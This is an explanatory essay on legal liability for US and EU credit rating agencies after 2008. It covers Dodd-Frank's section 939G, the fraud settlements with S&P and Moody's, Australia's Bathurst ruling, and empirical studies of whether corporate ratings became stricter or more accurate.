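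The Massachusetts attorney general, Martha Coakley, objected in March 2011 that the letters defeated the purpose of section 939G. She also warned that issuers who relied on the letters might still be breaking Regulation AB and could face claims from investors or state governments. The SEC could have created a proper exemption by rule, but it would have had to explain publicly why it was undoing what Congress had just done.

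House Republicans tried to restore the exemption, as GlobalCapital's *Republicans Move To Reinstate Credit-Rater Liability Exemption* reported, but section 939G is still law. Investors in mortgage securities issued before Dodd-Frank tried to hold the agencies liable under section 11 as underwriters, but a federal appeals court rejected this argument in May 2011. The court left open whether agencies could be liable as experts under the new law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Declines to Impose Securities Act Liability Against Rating Agencies* (2011). Courts are unlikely to face that question while agencies withhold their consent.

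The SEC could have resolved the conflict when it rewrote its rules for asset-backed securities. The SEC (2014) stopped using ratings to decide which issuers qualified for shelf registration, a faster procedure in which one registration covers a series of sales. But it left in place both the requirement to disclose ratings in the prospectus and the relief from that requirement.

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that regulators had thwarted Congress's intent throughout the Dodd-Frank rating reforms. He was also one of ten signatories to Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The letter contrasts the agencies, which had largely escaped liability to investors, with the banks, which had paid an estimated $250 billion over mortgage securities since 2009.

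In September 2025, the SEC (2025) asked the public whether to change its rules for asset-backed securities again. It asked about data on individual home loans and the definition of an asset-backed security, and invited comments on the rest of the system. SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, argued in *Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Disclosures and Enhancements to Asset-Backed Securities* (2025) that the requirement to identify rating agencies was outdated because issuers had not complied with it since the repeal of Rule 436(g).

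The SEC does not appear to have proposed a change to that requirement since. Relief that was meant to last six months is therefore in its seventeenth year. The online Code of Federal Regulations still included the full text of Rule 436(g) in June 2026, under *Consents required in special cases*, although the rule has had no force since 2010. If the SEC took SIFMA's advice, issuers of asset-backed securities could leave out ratings as freely as other companies do, which would end the contradiction in the agencies' favour.

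Withdrawing the Ford Credit letter would have the opposite effect, but it would no longer reach the mortgage securities that prompted the law. In the Federal Register (2025), the SEC counted 52 issuers of registered residential mortgage-backed securities without a government-backed guarantee in 2004. There have been no new registered deals since the third quarter of 2013. Issuers now sell these securities privately to large institutions, with no registration statement and so no liability under section 11. SIFMA blames the lack of registered deals on requirements to provide loan data and to keep reporting for decades. A stricter policy on ratings would mainly affect the securities that issuers still register, such as those backed by car loans.

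### Can a forecaster accept liability?

The agencies argued that section 11 would make them liable for failing to predict the future. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, lawyers working for Moody's, told the SEC in 2009 that agencies might be unable to issue ratings under the threat of "crushing liability". They pointed out that investors would not have to prove an agency was at fault, and that the agency would have to prove it had taken care. Moody's chief operating officer, Michel Madelain, expected agencies to rate fewer borrowers, which would make credit scarcer, especially for smaller borrowers.

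An agency could raise its fees to cover occasional lawsuits, but losses on rated debt tend to occur together. Suppose an agency has rated 1,000 deals, each with a 0.5% chance of leading to a $100 million court award. It should expect five awards totaling $500 million, which it could cover by adding $500,000 to each fee. If the awards are independent, the chance of more than 12 is only about one in 500.

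Now suppose that the risk comes entirely from a crash, which has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and would lead to awards on 10% of the deals. The average is still five awards, but the agency will face either none or 100. In a crash it would owe $10 billion, well above the three largest agencies' combined revenue in 2007. An insurer would be reluctant to cover that risk because the losses would come all at once. The safest tranche of a CDO turned out to be dangerous for the same reason.

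The usual reply is that section 11 requires experts to take reasonable care, not to guarantee results, so an agency that took such care would owe nothing even if every bond it rated defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office called this standard a "duty of competence", a phrase from the House report on the 1933 act. The office also noted that section 11 had drawn similar predictions of ruin at the start, yet led to no substantial award in its first 30 years.

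The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision supports this reply. The Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false under section 11 just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still be misleading if readers would assume the speaker had made inquiries that were never made. Applied to ratings, this rule would protect an analyst whose honest rating turned out to be wrong, but not one who had skipped work that investors assumed had been done.

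An agency might have been able to defend the house-price forecast behind its mortgage ratings, which nearly everyone got wrong. It would have had more trouble defending its failure to ask for larger cushions against losses on pools full of loans with little documentation. The unpublished, looser default standard that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings would have been the hardest to defend.

So the agencies' argument works against a rule that makes them guarantee their ratings, but it is much weaker against one that requires only reasonable care. An agency could still face many damage awards at once, because it uses the same model for hundreds of deals. If a court found one assumption in that model careless, every rating based on it would be open to challenge, and judges and juries would evaluate the assumption after the losses had occurred. Congress could have limited this risk by capping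 damages at some multiple of the agency's fees, but section 939G has no such cap. The only limit is in section 11, which bars investors from recovering more than the public offering price.

### Why the refusal worked

Accountants also dislike being sued, but they routinely consent to section 11 liability because a company cannot register securities without audited accounts. An auditor who refused consent would have nothing useful to sell. A rating loses very little value when it moves from the prospectus to a term sheet, because investors can still read it and use it to meet their own rules about which bonds they may buy.

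Section 939G therefore attached liability to ratings published in registration statements, and the agencies could lose little by withholding consent to that use. Their refusal instead hurt issuers, who needed to include the ratings to comply with Regulation AB, and investors who wanted registered securities. Congress had left the agencies free to refuse and had not told the SEC what to do if they did.

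The agencies might not have been able to hold out for long. If the public market had stayed closed, any agency willing to consent could have had all of its business. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office thought the SEC should have given the market time to find a price for the new liability, or registered new agencies willing to accept it. Either might have worked, but Cross noted that few issuers were using the registered market at the time, so the agencies had little business to lose. Some deals could also have moved to the private market, where the agencies would have earned fees without the liability. One day was too short to test any of this, and once the SEC had given issuers relief, no agency had anything to gain by consenting first.

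A better rule would have applied the duty of care to every rating an agency issued, wherever it appeared. Congress could also have made consent a condition of registration as an NRSRO, since many investors' rules still require ratings from an NRSRO. Either change would have made the agencies choose between accepting the liability and giving up much of their business.

### The EU's liability rule of 2013

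The European Union took roughly the first of these approaches. In 2013 it added Article 35a to its regulation on credit rating agencies, giving investors and issuers a right to damages. This right does not depend on the agency's consent, but claimants have to prove much more than under section 11.

| | Section 933 (US) | Section 11 after section 939G (US) | Article 35a (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings covered | Those in any document | Those quoted in a registration statement with consent | Those covered by the EU regulation |
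| Fault | Knowing or reckless failure to investigate or verify | Lack of reasonable care | Intentional or grossly negligent breach of listed EU rules |
| Burden of proof | On the investor | On the agency, to prove its care | On the investor or issuer |
| Can the agency avoid it by refusing consent? | No | Yes | No |

The rules listed in the EU regulation include duties to manage conflicts of interest and to use rigorous methods. A claimant must show that the agency broke one of these rules, that the breach affected the rating and that it caused the loss. An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. Other EU rules require financial institutions to make their own assessments instead of relying mechanically on ratings. A pension fund that bought a bond only because of its AAA rating could therefore have a weaker claim.

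Issuers can't sue under section 11 over a rating that was too low. An agency that can be sued under it only for ratings that are too high has a reason to rate everyone lower. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that US corporate ratings fell after the act.

No court appears to have awarded damages under Article 35a. Agencies may have behaved well, or no rating failure since 2013 may have been large enough to justify a lawsuit. But the rule is also hard to use. National law decides what counts as gross negligence, so the same conduct could lead to liability in one country but not another. Most European courts also give claimants far less access to a defendant's internal documents than US courts do, and claimants would usually need those documents to prove that a breach changed a rating.

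## The fraud cases against S&P and Moody's

The American law of 2010 and the European law of 2013 came too late to cover the mortgage ratings, so investors and governments had to sue under older laws. They also had to show that the ratings were more than honest mistakes.

Suppose an agency rates a security AAA and the security defaults. A claimant could blame the agency on any of three grounds:

- **Error.** The rating was wrong, although the agency worked carefully and believed it.
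- **Careless method.** The agency believed the rating but had no reasonable basis for it, perhaps because it never tested an important assumption.
- **Insincerity.** The agency did not believe the rating, or it misled investors about how it produced its ratings.

US courts generally do not hold a forecaster liable just for being wrong. A careless forecaster is liable only to people it owes a duty of care, and courts disagree about whether a rating agency owes that duty to investors who never hired it. Publishing a rating that the agency does not believe can amount to fraud, but the claimant needs evidence of what people at the agency believed.

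### The free-speech defence

The agencies' best-known defence is that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions. Under Supreme Court cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a publisher is liable for a false statement on a matter of public concern only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, a standard called "actual malice". If this standard applies to ratings, an agency cannot be liable for carelessness alone, however bad its model was.

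The California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees’ Retirement System v. Moody’s Investors Service, Inc* (2014) reviews how other courts have handled this defence. One court applied the actual malice standard to ratings of the energy company Enron, because the finances of such a large public company concern everyone. Several others refused to apply it to ratings of securities that only selected institutions could buy. A 1985 Supreme Court decision supported their refusal, because it denied the protection to a credit report sent to just five subscribers.

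The defence therefore works best for ordinary corporate bonds and worst for complicated private deals. The issuer-pays model also strengthens the defence, because an agency that publishes its ratings for free looks more like a newspaper than one that sells them to subscribers.

### Investor suits that failed

Investors often lost before a court had to consider the agencies' free-speech defense. Five Ohio public pension funds bought 308 AAA-rated mortgage securities between 2005 and 2008 and estimated their losses at $457 million. They sued S&P, Moody's and Fitch, but a trial judge dismissed the case in 2011 and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

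The appeals court relied on state law in *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's Financial Services* (Gibbons, 2012). It rejected the negligence claim partly because the agencies owed the funds no duty of care. Ohio law limits this duty to small groups whose reliance the speaker specifically foresees, and New York law is at least as strict. But any investor could have bought 254 of the 308 securities, and thousands of large institutions could have bought the other 54.

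Gibbons also described a rating as a "predictive opinion", which is not false merely because the prediction fails. A rating might still be a misrepresentation if the agency didn't believe it. But the funds based their complaint on public reports about the agencies' general practices, and didn't connect those facts to the rating of any security they had bought. Evidence that an agency generally cut corners was not enough to show that it disbelieved a particular rating.

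The investors in the Lehman case, who had bought about $155 billion of mortgage securities, tried to avoid the question of whether the agencies believed their ratings by suing them as underwriters under section 11. They argued that the agencies had acted as underwriters by telling banks which changes to a deal would earn a AAA rating. Their complaints quoted a Moody's officer: "You start with a rating and build a deal around a rating."

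The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the argument in *In re Lehman Brothers Mortgage-Backed Securities Litigation* (2011). As Seyfarth's *In re Lehman Bros. Mortgage-Backed Securities Litigation* (2011) explains, the law covers people who take part in buying, offering or selling securities, so helping to design them is not enough. The court did not decide whether anyone had made a false statement.

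### CalPERS and the secret portfolios

The pension fund CalPERS got further with a claim that the rating agencies' methods were careless. In 2006 and early 2007, its agents bought about $1.3 billion of AAA debt from three structured investment vehicles (SIVs). An SIV borrows for short periods at low interest rates and buys longer-term securities that pay more, such as RMBS and CDOs. When its debts fall due, it usually repays them by borrowing again. All three SIVs collapsed, and CalPERS said it lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

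In 2014 the California Court of Appeal let the claim against S&P and Moody's continue. California law can treat a professional opinion as a statement of fact if the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. The SIVs kept their portfolios secret, so investors could not check the ratings, but the agencies continuously monitored the SIVs and set requirements for how they were built. The court concluded that the ratings could be statements about the SIVs' present condition as well as predictions.

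The main evidence of carelessness concerned the agencies' assumption that if a crisis stopped an SIV from borrowing, it could sell its securities to repay investors. Ann Rutledge, who had held a senior ratings job at Moody's, argued in a declaration for CalPERS that this assumption had no basis in evidence or logic. There were 28 SIVs with hundreds of billions of dollars of structured securities, and the crisis that stopped them from borrowing would also make those securities hard to sell. The mistake resembled underestimating how often home loans default together.

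Moody's had warned users of its website not to rely on ratings for any investment decision. The court did not think this warning or CalPERS's own expertise defeated the claim. It noted that Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, had told Congress in 2009 that investors in structured finance lacked the information to form their own views.

The agencies also argued that the 2006 act barred the suit because it stops states from regulating rating methods. The court replied that a duty not to issue misleading ratings does not necessarily dictate a method, but it allowed the agencies to raise the argument again.

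The court decided only that CalPERS had enough evidence to continue, not that the agencies had been careless. It left the free-speech defence open because it was unclear how public the ratings had been. It also upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the S&P email about a deal "structured by cows" as irrelevant or speculative. CalPERS later settled with both agencies, so no jury decided the case.

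### United States v. S&P

The Justice Department began investigating in November 2009 and sued S&P in February 2013. It sought as much as $5 billion under the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after hundreds of savings institutions failed.

FIRREA lets the government seek civil penalties for certain crimes, including mail and wire fraud, without proving them beyond reasonable doubt. Unlike private investors, the Justice Department could demand documents before suing, had ten years to bring a case, and did not have to show that S&P owed anyone a duty of care. But the department had rarely used these penalties, and Standard & Poor's (2013) said using them against a rating agency would be unprecedented.

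S&P also complained that the government was suing it for failing to predict a housing crash that virtually everyone had missed. That would have been a good answer to a claim of error, but the government alleged insincerity. Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) describes two accusations:

- S&P told investors that its ratings were objective and independent, although it had altered its CDO models and held back downgrades to protect its market share.
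- Between March and October 2007, S&P issued ratings on more than 700 CDOs that did not reflect its true opinion.

The government did not have to prove that any rating was wrong to support its accusation about independence. If an agency promises that its business interests do not influence its ratings, and they do, the promise is false even if every bond is repaid.

S&P replied that its claims of independence were "puffery", the legal term for vague boasting that no reasonable buyer would rely on. In July 2013, Judge David Carter called this argument "deeply and unavoidably troubling", according to Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*. S&P wrote in its published code, for example, that the issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in the rating. Carter had already written in a tentative ruling that such "shalls" and "must nots" went beyond aspiration,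 as Orrick's *Where There’s Smoke, There’s FIRREA (Part Two)* reports.

Another court had reached the opposite conclusion about similar statements. When shareholders sued S&P's parent company in New York, a judge called its claims of independence "mere commercial puffery", and an appeals court upheld the decision, according to Orrick. Those plaintiffs had bought the company's stock, not debt it rated, but that difference does not fully reconcile the two rulings.

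S&P also argued that the government had not properly alleged that S&P disbelieved its own CDO ratings. Carter thought the allegations were sufficient. According to the government, S&P knew that the mortgage securities inside the CDOs were deteriorating and that this should affect the ratings, but issued the ratings without adjusting them.

Finally, S&P argued that it could not have schemed to take investors' money, because issuers paid its fees. Carter answered that issuers routinely passed these fees on to investors, so the investors were paying S&P indirectly.

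Carter was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he had to assume the allegations were true. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in February 2015, before a trial could test them. Half went to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, which had filed their own suits. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt.

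### What S&P admitted

S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it agreed to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes its conduct. According to the document, S&P was updating its model for rating CDOs in 2004 and 2005. The head of the CDO group wanted the new version to have little effect on speculative-grade deals, so that S&P would not lose business. For investment-grade deals, he wanted ratings to improve by two or three notches, so that S&P would gain market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would hurt the business.

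In July 2005, an investment bank warned S&P that the new model would make it lose an advantage over Moody's and Fitch in rating some CDOs. S&P then slowed the model's release.

The statement also describes what S&P knew about the subprime securities that it had already rated:

- **November 2006.** The head of the team that monitored RMBS circulated a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble.XLS". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, severely delinquent loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest rated tranche.
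- **February 2007.** The team recommended public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings on only 18 tranches, from 11 deals.
- **June 2007.** Analysts reviewed all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, severely delinquent loans exceeded the entire cushion on average.
- **July 2007.** S&P put 612 classes of subprime securities on watch for downgrades on July 10, and announced large-scale downgrades two days later.

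From February 7 to July 10, S&P kept rating CDOs that contained large amounts of subprime debt without adjusting its method for the downgrades it expected. This is the strongest evidence in the case, because a failure to predict house prices cannot explain it. S&P's analysts had already become more pessimistic about the mortgage securities, but S&P still based its CDO ratings on the old forecast. Griffin and Tang had found a similar gap between the teams that rated new CDOs and those that monitored old ones.

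Other parts of the statement are more ambiguous. After the February decision, the head of the monitoring team wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were preventing her from downgrading subprime securities. The statement also contains little about why S&P initially rated the mortgage securities of 2005 and 2006 so highly.

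Each side described the settlement in its own favour. In the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, an official said S&P had admitted facts that made clear its "unlawful role in the financial crisis". S&P's parent company emphasized that the settlement contained no findings against it.

### Moody's and its published standard

Moody's settled in January 2017 for $864 million. The federal government received $437.5 million as a penalty under the 1989 act, and 21 states and the District of Columbia shared the rest, according to JD Supra's *Moody's Settles RMBS CDO Ratings Claims*. The Justice Department never sued Moody's. The settlement ended suits by Connecticut, Mississippi and South Carolina and resolved potential claims by the other governments. Moody's (2017) stressed that the settlement contained no finding of any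 violation of law.

But Moody's did acknowledge that it had "used a more lenient standard than it had itself published", in the words of an official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $864 Million Settlement*. The lenient standard was an internal model that Moody's used for most tranches of certain mortgage securities, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Settles Pre-Crisis Rating Charges for $864 Million* (2017). Griffin and Tang had found a similar discrepancy in the CDO ratings of an agency they did not name.

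This kind of misstatement is easier to prove than most, because a court can compare the standard the agency published with the one it used. But the comparison works only if the published standard is precise. Liability for broken promises can therefore give agencies a reason to describe their grades more vaguely, which would make their forecasts even harder to check.

### The Bathurst judgment

No American case over the mortgage-era ratings led to a final judgment on how carefully S&P or Moody's had worked. The Federal Court of Australia did rule on this question, in a case about a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a highly leveraged bet on the credit of large companies. The bet was designed to grow after losses to win them back.

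The Dutch bank ABN Amro created the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in 2006, and S&P rated it AAA. Local councils in the Australian state of New South Wales bought the notes between November 2006 and June 2007. Greenacre and O'Connor's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* reports that the notes fell to less than 10% of their purchase value.

In November 2012, Justice Jayne Jagot ruled that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors. She treated the AAA rating as a claim about S&P's opinion of the notes, and examined whether S&P had good grounds for that opinion. S&P had relied on information from ABN Amro, the bank selling the notes, and some potential investors had asked why its model left out certain risks, according to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*.

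Jagot also rejected the argument that the global financial crisis was the real cause of the councils' losses, in a passage reprinted in North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012). An agency can be liable for a careless rating even if a crisis followed it.

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in 2014. In *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012), the law firm Jones Day called the original judgment the first known decision of its type in the common law world. The judgment recognized a duty of care to potential investors, a group that Ohio and New York courts would probably have considered too large to be owed such a duty.

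The ruling may not help every investor, though. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that a duty of care is much harder to establish if the investors are sophisticated or the product is fairly simple. CalPERS, with its size and expertise, might have found it harder to win in Australia than the councils did.

### Large penalties without a verdict

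S&P and Moody's agreed to pay American governments about $2.24 billion in total, which is less than 40% of the three largest agencies' combined revenue in 2007. The settlements came roughly eight and ten years after the mortgage market collapsed, which weakened them as a deterrent. An S&P manager deciding in 2005 whether to release a stricter model could expect the release to lose the company business that year, while any penalty was a decade away, under a law the government had never used against a rating agency.

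The federal penalties relied on the 1989 act, not Dodd-Frank. Both cases settled without a trial verdict, so they did not resolve how much evidence of commercial pressure is enough to make a rating fraudulent.

There is no well-known case of an investor winning damages by relying on section 933 of Dodd-Frank, perhaps partly because highly rated debt has not collapsed on the scale of 2007 and 2008 since then. The section also applies only to federal securities fraud suits, so it does not create the state-law duty of care that the Ohio pension funds lacked.

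## Corporate bond ratings after Dodd-Frank

The threat of lawsuits under section 933 can change an agency's behaviour even if no investor ever wins one. Corporate bonds are the best place to look for such a change, because companies kept selling them after 2008, while new home-loan securities without a government guarantee almost disappeared. In the best-known study, Dimitrov and colleagues found that corporate ratings were lower after Dodd-Frank but no more accurate. Later researchers mostly agree that ratings became stricter but disagree about their accuracy.

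### What changed in July 2010

Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 rating announcements that Moody's, S&P and Fitch made between January 2006 and May 2012 about bonds of US companies outside the financial industry. The announcements included upgrades, downgrades, first ratings and confirmations. The researchers compared the 18,606 announcements made up to July 21, 2010, the day Dodd-Frank became law, with the 8,019 made after it.

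Only part of the act was in force during the years studied. Section 933 and the SEC's power to suspend an agency over inaccurate ratings took effect at once, but the rules on publishing performance came only in 2014. The study therefore tests the effect of liability and expected penalties, but not of disclosure.

The researchers set two hypotheses against each other:

- **Disciplining.** Agencies that fear penalties check their facts, improve their methods and supervise their analysts better, so ratings become more accurate.
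- **Reputation.** Agencies that fear penalties protect themselves by rating everyone lower, whatever their analysts believe. More companies then get a poor rating they don't deserve, and investors learn to take downgrades less seriously.

Lower ratings would fit either hypothesis, because an agency that stopped inflating its ratings would also lower them. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to check whether the low ratings were justified and measure how strongly prices reacted to downgrades.

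### When a needless warning pays

The reputation hypothesis depends on agencies being penalized mostly for ratings that are too high. Investors may sue an agency if a company defaults soon after the agency rated it investment grade, but they are very unlikely to sue if a company rated speculative grade survives.

Suppose an agency thinks a company will default with probability *p*, and must decide whether to warn investors by giving the company a speculative-grade rating. A missed default causes the agency a loss *L*, including lawsuits and lost trust. A needless warning causes it a loss *C*, mainly the risk that an annoyed client leaves.

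If the agency gives no warning, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it warns, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Warning is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

| Cost of a missed default | The agency warns if the chance of default is above |
|---|---|
| One fifth of *C* | 83% |
| Equal to *C* | 50% |
| 10 times *C* | 9% |

If a new law raises *L* from *C* to 10*C*, the agency starts to warn about companies with a 10% chance of default, and nine out of ten of them will survive. Its analysts may be as good at estimating *p* as before.

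The lower threshold also makes each warning less informative. A warning at a 50% threshold means that default is more likely than not, but at a 9% threshold the company's chance of default could be 10% or 90%, so the price of its bonds should fall less after a warning. The absence of a warning, though, becomes more reassuring.

Whether this is harmful depends on the agency's starting threshold. Issuer-paid fees raise *C*. If they had made a needless warning five times as costly to the agency as a missed default, it would warn only when the probability of default was above 83%. A law that made missed defaults five times as costly would then correct inflated ratings by bringing the threshold back to 50%. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which litigation risk is "two-edged", because it can lead an agency to investigate more carefully or to bias its ratings downward.

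Section 933 should in principle encourage agencies to investigate, because it targets reckless failures to check facts, not optimism as such. An agency that had checked the facts could defend itself. But the defence would still cost money and might expose embarrassing emails, so even a careful agency has some reason to avoid giving a BBB rating to a company that might later fail.

### Why an honest adviser might shade its advice

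In the calculation above, the agency responds to a penalty. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) showed that an adviser may give misleading advice even without a penalty, and even if the adviser wants exactly what the listener wants. In his main example, a policy expert conceals a sincere view for fear of seeming prejudiced. In another, an investor suspects a financial adviser of trying to offload unwanted stock.

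Applied to ratings, the model works like this:

1. A bond is either safe or risky, with equal probability. The adviser sees a signal that is usually right, though not always.
2. The adviser may be honest, in which case it shares the investor's interests. Or it may be biased, in which case it wants the investor to buy whatever the signal says. The investor doesn't know which.
3. The adviser calls the bond safe or risky, and the investor decides how much to buy.
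4. The investor finds out what happened to the bond and revises the estimate of whether the adviser is honest. The two then go through the same steps with a new bond.

In the second round, the adviser has no reputation to protect, so an honest one reports its signal and a biased one always says "safe". The investor gives more weight to "safe" from an adviser with a good reputation, so even an adviser that only wants to be useful has a reason to build a good reputation in the first round.

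The damage comes from how the investor judges the first round. Suppose the signal is right 75% of the time, the investor initially sees a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, an honest adviser reports its signal, and a biased one always says "safe". Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| First-round advice | What happened | Chance that the adviser is honest | Investor's belief in a "safe" verdict next time |
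|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The bond was safe | 43% | 57% |
| "Safe" | The bond was risky | 20% | 53% |
| "Risky" | Either | 100% | 75% |

An adviser that correctly calls a bond safe loses reputation, because a biased adviser would have said the same. One that calls it risky gains reputation even if it was wrong. An honest adviser whose information suggests the bond is safe therefore has to choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. Morris proves that first-round advice conveys no information if later decisions matter enough.

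Morris found that concern for reputation can also make a biased adviser behave better and help the investor learn whether its adviser is biased. These benefits can outweigh the lost information, depending on the model's parameters. The result also requires that the adviser cannot prove what it saw, so it applies better to an analyst's judgement of a company's prospects than to facts that the agency can document.

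Investors in the model know that the adviser shades its advice and adjust for it, so they lose information but are not systematically misled. Contracts and rules tied to ratings are based on the published rating, without any such adjustment, so shaded ratings can hurt companies even if investors adjust for the shading.

### Lower ratings and weaker reactions

In the raw figures, the average rating rose from about BB+ to BBB- after Dodd-Frank, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of rating announcements to 39.2%. A false warning here is a speculative-grade rating on a bond that does not default within a year.

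But companies had also become healthier, with higher profits, less debt and steadier share prices. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore compared the ratings of companies with similar finances before and after the act. Their model of rating levels controlled for profit margins, interest payments, debt, size, the riskiness of the company's shares and the rating agency. Their model of false warnings controlled for similar factors, plus the bond's remaining life and recent returns on Treasury bonds.

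With these controls, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the act, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a bond had a 45% chance of a false warning before the act, multiplying its odds by 1.84 would raise that chance to about 60%.

The researchers also measured how far prices fell when an agency announced a downgrade, since a downgrade should move prices more if it gives investors new information. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.023% before the act and 0.654% after it. Share prices fell relative to the market by an average of 2.461% over three days before the act and 1.248% after it. Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

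Finally, they compared industries by Fitch's market share, which Becker and Milbourn had used to study competition. Ratings fell most where Fitch was weak, which is where S&P and Moody's should have the most valuable reputations to protect. If the act had mainly stopped ratings inflation, ratings should have fallen most where Fitch was strong, because Becker and Milbourn had found the most inflation there.

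| | All industries | Quarter with the lowest Fitch share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times | 2.27 times | No significant change |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times | 8.21 times | 1.35 times |
| Fall in bond price on a downgrade | 1.023% to 0.654% | 1.485% to 0.402% | 0.869% to 0.904% |
| Fall in share price on a downgrade | 2.461% to 1.248% | 3.890% to 0.914% | 2.138% to 1.472% |

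The evidence from prices is weaker than these averages suggest. The median fall in bond prices was almost the same before and after the act, at about 0.25%, so the change in the average came from fewer very large falls. The difference for shares was significant only at the 10% level, although the median share-price fall clearly shrank.

Downgrades also became smaller, which would weaken reactions even if each notch conveyed as much news as before. In the bond sample, the average downgrade shrank from 1.41 notches to 1.17. The price fall per notch therefore shrank from about 0.73% to 0.56%, a weakening of 23%, compared with 36% before adjusting for the size of downgrades. For shares, the same adjustment reduces the weakening from 49% to 42%.

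### What counts as a false warning

The figure of 1.84 is weaker evidence of a decline in accuracy than it sounds, because it depends on a definition that counts nearly every speculative-grade rating as a mistake. In S&P's figures, 4.17% of BB companies default within three years, so even if BB ratings were perfectly calibrated, at least 95% of them would count as false warnings over a single year.

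Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is stringent. They tried counting defaults over two years instead of one, and counting only ratings of B+ or lower as warnings, and got similar results. Neither change solves the problem, because most companies rated B also survive for two years.

In practice, the two main results measure almost the same thing, which is how often agencies gave speculative-grade ratings. The false-warning figure is larger mostly because its model is different. The false-warning model distinguishes only between investment and speculative grade, while the model of rating levels averages over the whole scale. The false-warning model also controls for Treasury returns and predicts fewer false warnings when they are high. Those returns averaged 13.5% after the act, against 5.3% before. By a rough calculation, that control alone accounts for a factor of 1.3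 out of the 1.84, although removing it would change the model's other estimates too.

A stricter agency should miss fewer defaults, and that benefit could offset the harm from its extra caution. The study could measure the harm but had no way to detect the benefit, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, either before or after the act.

A better test would measure calibration. The researchers considered estimating each company's default probability from market data but decided against it because the grades have no stated probabilities for comparison. If speculative-grade bonds became safer, the agencies might have been giving needless warnings or correcting grades that were too generous.

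### The recession as a rival explanation

The years before the act included the worst recession since the 1930s, while the period studied after it covered only 22 months, all during the recovery. Agencies try to keep ratings stable, so ratings lag when profits recover quickly. They could therefore look too low in a model that compares them with current finances, even if the law had not changed.

Dimitrov and colleagues' results held when they added economic growth, share prices and analysts' profit forecasts to the model, and when they limited the sample to companies rated both before and after the act.

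The most informative check used the 2001 recession, which came before Dodd-Frank. Ratings were also lower and false warnings more common after that recession, so both results can appear without the act, though the Enron and WorldCom scandals also put agencies under pressure then. After 2001, however, the extra caution was no greater where Fitch had a small market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades as strongly as before.

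Most of the case against Dodd-Frank therefore rests on the comparison between industries. The sample has only 11 industries, so the quarter with the lowest Fitch share contains about three, and which three could change from year to year. Fitch's share was lowest in consumer durables in 2006 and in business equipment in 2012. Some of the striking differences in that group may therefore come from comparing carmakers in a crisis with technology companies in a recovery.

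The researchers also varied the date dividing the before and after periods to see whether the effect grew as the law became more certain. With a dividing date of July 2009, when the first bill contained little about agencies, the change in false warnings was not significant. The odds of a false warning were 1.42 times as high with a date of December 2009, 1.84 times with July 2010 and 2.19 times with May 2011. One would expect this pattern if agencies were responding to the act, but a steady drift during the recovery would produce much the same pattern.

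### Evidence that ratings improved

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. He compared ratings from 2004 to June 2007, before the crisis, with those from July 2009 to 2013. He looked at every outstanding rating once a year as well as at new announcements, because an agency that leaves a rating alone is still making a forecast.

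| Outstanding ratings | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-ordering score (0.5 is chance, 1 is nearly perfect) | 0.782 | 0.923 |
| Defaulting bonds that were investment grade a year earlier | 27.1% | 0% |
| Surviving bonds with a speculative-grade rating | 41.5% | 33.7% |
| Ratings that fell more than three notches in a year | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Agencies also recognized trouble sooner. The average rating a year before default fell from between B and B+ before the crisis to about CCC+ afterwards.

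Controlling for companies' finances, deHaan found that the odds of a false warning fell by about 26%. They fell by about 35% in his sample of announcements, which is the most similar to the sample Dimitrov and colleagues used. He also found that outstanding ratings were about 0.3 notches lower than companies with the same finances would have received before the crisis. This supports the view that agencies became stricter, but their ratings also became better at identifying the companies that would default.

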